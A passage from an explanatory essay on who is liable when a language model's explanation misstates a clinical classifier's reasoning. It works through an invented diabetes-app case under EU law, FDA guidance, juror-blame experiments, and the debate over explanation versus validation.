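In this case, only the fourth comparison shows a mismatch. Without the saved prompt, nobody could tell a bug in the hospital's software from a mistake by the language model.

Running the language model again cannot show what the original explanation said. If the model reverses this sign in one run out of 20, a new run will get the sign right 95% of the time, even if the original got it wrong. The provider may also have withdrawn the version that wrote the original.

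Each of these records is another copy of sensitive health data that the hospital has to protect, but a hospital that deletes them early may not have them when an error is discovered. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. The error in the invented patient's case came to light after eight months, so logs kept only for the minimum period would have been gone by then.

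### European rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a right to an explanation, but it probably wouldn't help this patient. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

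The right in Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education and credit. Medical devices are instead classed as high-risk through the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Software intended to diagnose or predict disease normally counts as a medical device in the EU, so the right does not cover most clinical classifiers. Annex III does include a few health-related uses, including emergency patient triage, eligibility for public healthcare services and the pricing of health insurance.

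The invented case has a further problem, because the hospital didn't decide that the patient should stop running. The patient did.

A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force by late July 2026 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), has also changed the timetable. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* includes medical devices in the later group. Lawyers could argue about whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a separate chapter on monitoring and enforcement, so a patient would be unwise to count on the article before December 2027.

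Even where Article 86 applies, it gives little protection against an explanation that reverses the sign of a feature's effect. An organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it needn't say whether each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanation has to let people challenge a decision effectively. A false reason would not meet that standard, but courts have had little opportunity so far to rule on whether Article 86 requires it.

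The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets a stricter standard. When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as not creditworthy. The credit agency told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", and it disclosed a score that suggested very good credit. Its explanation therefore didn't match the result, much like an unfaithful language-model narrative.

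The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, and this is close to a counterfactual. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

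An unfaithful narrative shouldn't meet this standard. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), refers to both which data the system used and how it used them. The sentence about running correctly identifies activity as a feature the classifier used, but misstates how the classifier used it. An explanation written without access is even further from meeting the standard, because the organisation would have to compute the contributions to show that the explanation was right.

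The GDPR right may not apply. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but in the invented case a doctor approved the message and the patient chose what to do. Under an earlier ruling that widened the definition somewhat, a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The right might therefore apply to a hospital that automatically removed people with low scores from a screening programme, but it probably doesn't apply to an app that only informs its user.

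The patient may do better with the ordinary right to see their personal data, which doesn't depend on an automated decision. The court treated the credit profile the agency had generated as personal data. The same reasoning probably extends to the 26% and to any stored contributions, so a patient who asked for them could discover the −4, though it may take persistence. The credit customer won a final judgment in Austria in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the European court ruled in February 2025.

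### Compensation under the new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is more relevant to compensation for injury than a right to an explanation is, because it explicitly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so an app released earlier generally stays under the old rules.

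A hospital that builds its own system can count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes organisations that develop products for their own use. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which might include the language-model provider. A contract term cannot exclude liability to an injured person, so "AI can make mistakes" in the app's conditions would not by itself rule out a claim.

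The patient would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. The link may be the hardest to prove, because the patient already had diabetes before reading the sentence. A lawyer would need evidence that eight months without running caused damage the patient would otherwise have avoided, and the hospital could reply that people give up running for many reasons.

Proving the defect is easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. A company that has saved its prompts therefore has a strong reason to produce them. But the disclosure rule covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that never saved the prompt has nothing to disclose. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the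 claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. How readily they will do this when a log is missing is unknown.

A defendant might also argue that the narrative isn't a product. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the Court of Justice rejected a claim over a newspaper health column that had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that bad advice in a newspaper doesn't make the newspaper a defective product.

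The comparison with an app is imperfect because a newspaper prints advice that someone else wrote, whereas the app generates its text from one patient's data as part of its function. It seems more natural to treat the reversed sign as a software malfunction, but courts have not yet decided the question.

If the product claim failed, the patient could still sue the hospital or doctor for negligence under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but abandoned the proposal in 2025.

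### The American test of independent review

In the United States, much depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final but non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, gives the regulator's reading of the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

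- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as continuous glucose readings.
- It works from medical information, such as laboratory results.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A classifier for photographs of skin fails the first condition. A diabetes tool for doctors that uses a few routine test results might meet all four. The FDA gives the example of software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, which it doesn't intend to regulate if the software meets the other conditions. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would remain under FDA oversight. The FDA warns in its guidance that urgency makes people more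 likely to over-rely on automated suggestions, because they have no time to consider anything else.

For the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what data the software needs and how they developed and validated it. The output should also show relevant patient information, including missing or unexpected values. A hypothetical product in the guidance, trained on 100,000 cases, suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It doesn't meet the condition, partly because the doctor can't see which key variables influenced the recommendation.

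On a sensible reading, software that fills that gap with a generated narrative should still fail if the narrative reverses a sign or names the wrong variables, because the doctor would then be reviewing a false account of the prediction's basis.

But the condition concerns what the software is *intended* to let a professional do, and the FDA's recommendations for meeting it don't include testing whether generated text matches the computation. They mention usability testing, which might show that doctors understand the text but not that the text is true. Developers generally judge for themselves whether their software is exempt. An unfaithful narrative could therefore help a product avoid oversight that might have exposed the mismatch.

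The exemption covers only software for health professionals. Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The distinction makes sense if independent review is the safeguard, since most patients can't review a recommendation independently. The invented hospital's app might have been exempt if it had shown the 26% and its narrative only to doctors, but showing them to patients rules out the exemption.

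The FDA doesn't review every device before release. It has separate policies for low-risk and general wellness products, and Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the new guidance focuses on tools for professionals. According to MedTech Dive, the glucose-sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no premarket submission. Patients can therefore be less able to check an explanation themselves and have less assurance that a regulator has checked it.

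The FDA is considering changes to how it regulates medical devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises a discussion paper the agency issued in August 2026. The paper ranks risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The agency says patient-facing tools may carry more risk because patients may be less able to judge an output. It also asks how manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to an underlying language model. Such changes would matter to a hospital that had tested its narratives with an older version.

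The proposals include benchmarks that test communication as well as clinical knowledge, and repeated testing after release. A benchmark that scored only clarity and medical accuracy would miss the reversed sign, because the narrative is clear and the claim about hard exercise is roughly true. To catch the error, the benchmark would also have to include the classifier's contributions.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force and describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments.

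### How jurors assign blame

Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In a 2025 experiment published in NEJM AI, 1,334 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Some read that an AI had also examined the scan. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports the share who sided with the patient:

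| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears were wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors were significantly harsher on a radiologist who missed a problem when the AI had found it than when the AI had missed it too. The AI's miss alone did not significantly protect the radiologist, but telling jurors the AI's error rate appeared to help, perhaps because it made the radiologist's miss seem more understandable.

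A radiologist who expects this reaction has a reason to accept the AI's positive findings, even doubtful ones. The experiment doesn't show that radiologists respond this way, and it leaves out the opposite case, in which a doctor harms a patient by following a false alarm. The participants also received far less detail than real jurors would and didn't deliberate as a jury.

Workflow also seems to affect blame. In a 2026 follow-up, 282 participants judged a case in which an AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly dismissed it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference could plausibly be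 from 11 to 33 points.

In both versions, the radiologist reached the same conclusion and the patient suffered the same injury, so the second reading changed only how careful the radiologist seemed. Reading every scan twice also takes time. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) quotes a warning that radiologists are under pressure to go along with AI because the consequences of contradicting it could be too severe.

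Neither experiment tested explanatory text, so the studies don't show how a written explanation would affect a court's view of a doctor who read and rejected it. The explanation could count heavily against the doctor, but an obvious error in it could help justify the rejection.

### Accountability or a shift of blame

Supporters argue that explanations make it fair to hold clinicians responsible. A doctor who sees only "26%, high risk" can't say why they agreed with it. Reasons give the doctor something to compare with the patient's record. The American test of independent review is based on this idea.

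The objection is that an explanation can shift responsibility to the doctor without giving them real control. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish described people in this position as a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Lawton and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument about medicine, warning that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI.

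The invented case gives some support to both sides. If the app displayed the contributions, the doctor could have checked in a few seconds whether activity raised or lowered the predicted risk. If it displayed only the narrative, the doctor could have recognised that running is good for most people at risk of diabetes, but couldn't have known that the sentence misreported the classifier. It would then be reasonable to blame the doctor for approving bad advice, but not for failing to detect an unfaithful explanation.

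A doctor with hundreds of such messages a week might not even have those few seconds. Approval is a weak safeguard if the hospital hasn't allowed time for it, and the evidence that doctors resist wrong advice is uncertain.

American hospital and doctor groups have been urging the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A letter from the hospital association FAH (2026) is more moderate. It accepts that providers are responsible for the care they give, but asks that developers also be held responsible for harm their tools cause. MedTech Dive also reports that many hospitals lack the resources to evaluate or monitor AI.

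These groups have an obvious interest in the outcome, but the argument about resources is good, because a small hospital can't test a language model as thoroughly as the model's developer can. That doesn't mean the developer should always be responsible. In the invented case, the hospital chose the model, wrote the prompt and omitted the check, and a developer with thousands of customers can't inspect each of their prompts. If responsibility were matched to control, the hospital would bear most of it here, while a software vendor would bear most of it if the hospital had bought a finished product that it couldn't alter.

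### Explanation or validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that regulators and clinicians shouldn't rely on explanations of individual predictions. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced a classifier without showing whether the classifier used the right information there, so the reader has to guess. They also share Rudin's objection that such explanations are only approximations. They prefer thorough validation on varied groups of patients, with explanations kept mainly for developers and auditors looking for faults.

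Alex John London made a related argument in 2019, pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because experience and trials showed it was effective.

Critics have two good replies. One is that validation can miss a fault that an explanation would reveal. The 2015 model that treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk could have passed a test on similar hospital records and become dangerous only when doctors used it to decide who needed aggressive treatment. Ghassemi and colleagues could answer that finding such faults is an auditor's job, and that a doctor looking at one patient might never have noticed this one.

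The other reply is that a classifier that is right for 75% of patients may be wrong for a particular patient, and average accuracy is little help to a person who wants to contest a decision. The European ruling on credit scores rests on this interest in contesting decisions. An explanation serves that interest only if it is faithful, so this reply supports only faithful explanations.

Other researchers take a middle position. Sandeep Reddy replied to Ghassemi and colleagues in 2022 that explainability still has a role alongside validation. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann and colleagues, 2022) examined a system that detects cardiac arrest during emergency calls and concluded that the value of explanations depends on the setting, including who uses the system, what part it plays in the decision and how well it has been validated.

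The invented case suggests that it is partly a mistake to treat explanation and validation as alternatives. The classifier's prediction was right, and the classifier could have passed every validation test, but nobody had validated the narrative, which caused the harm.

A developer can test narratives for reversed signs as it would test any other component. If a sample of $n$ narratives contains no reversed signs, the highest error rate $p$ still reasonably compatible with that result (at the usual 95% level) satisfies

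$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if a test of 300 narratives found no errors, the true error rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, which would affect about 500 patients in an app with 50,000 users. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 narratives without an error, and the developer would have to repeat the test whenever the language model changed. Checking each narrative automatically before a patient reads it would be more practical, and could have caught the sentence about running.
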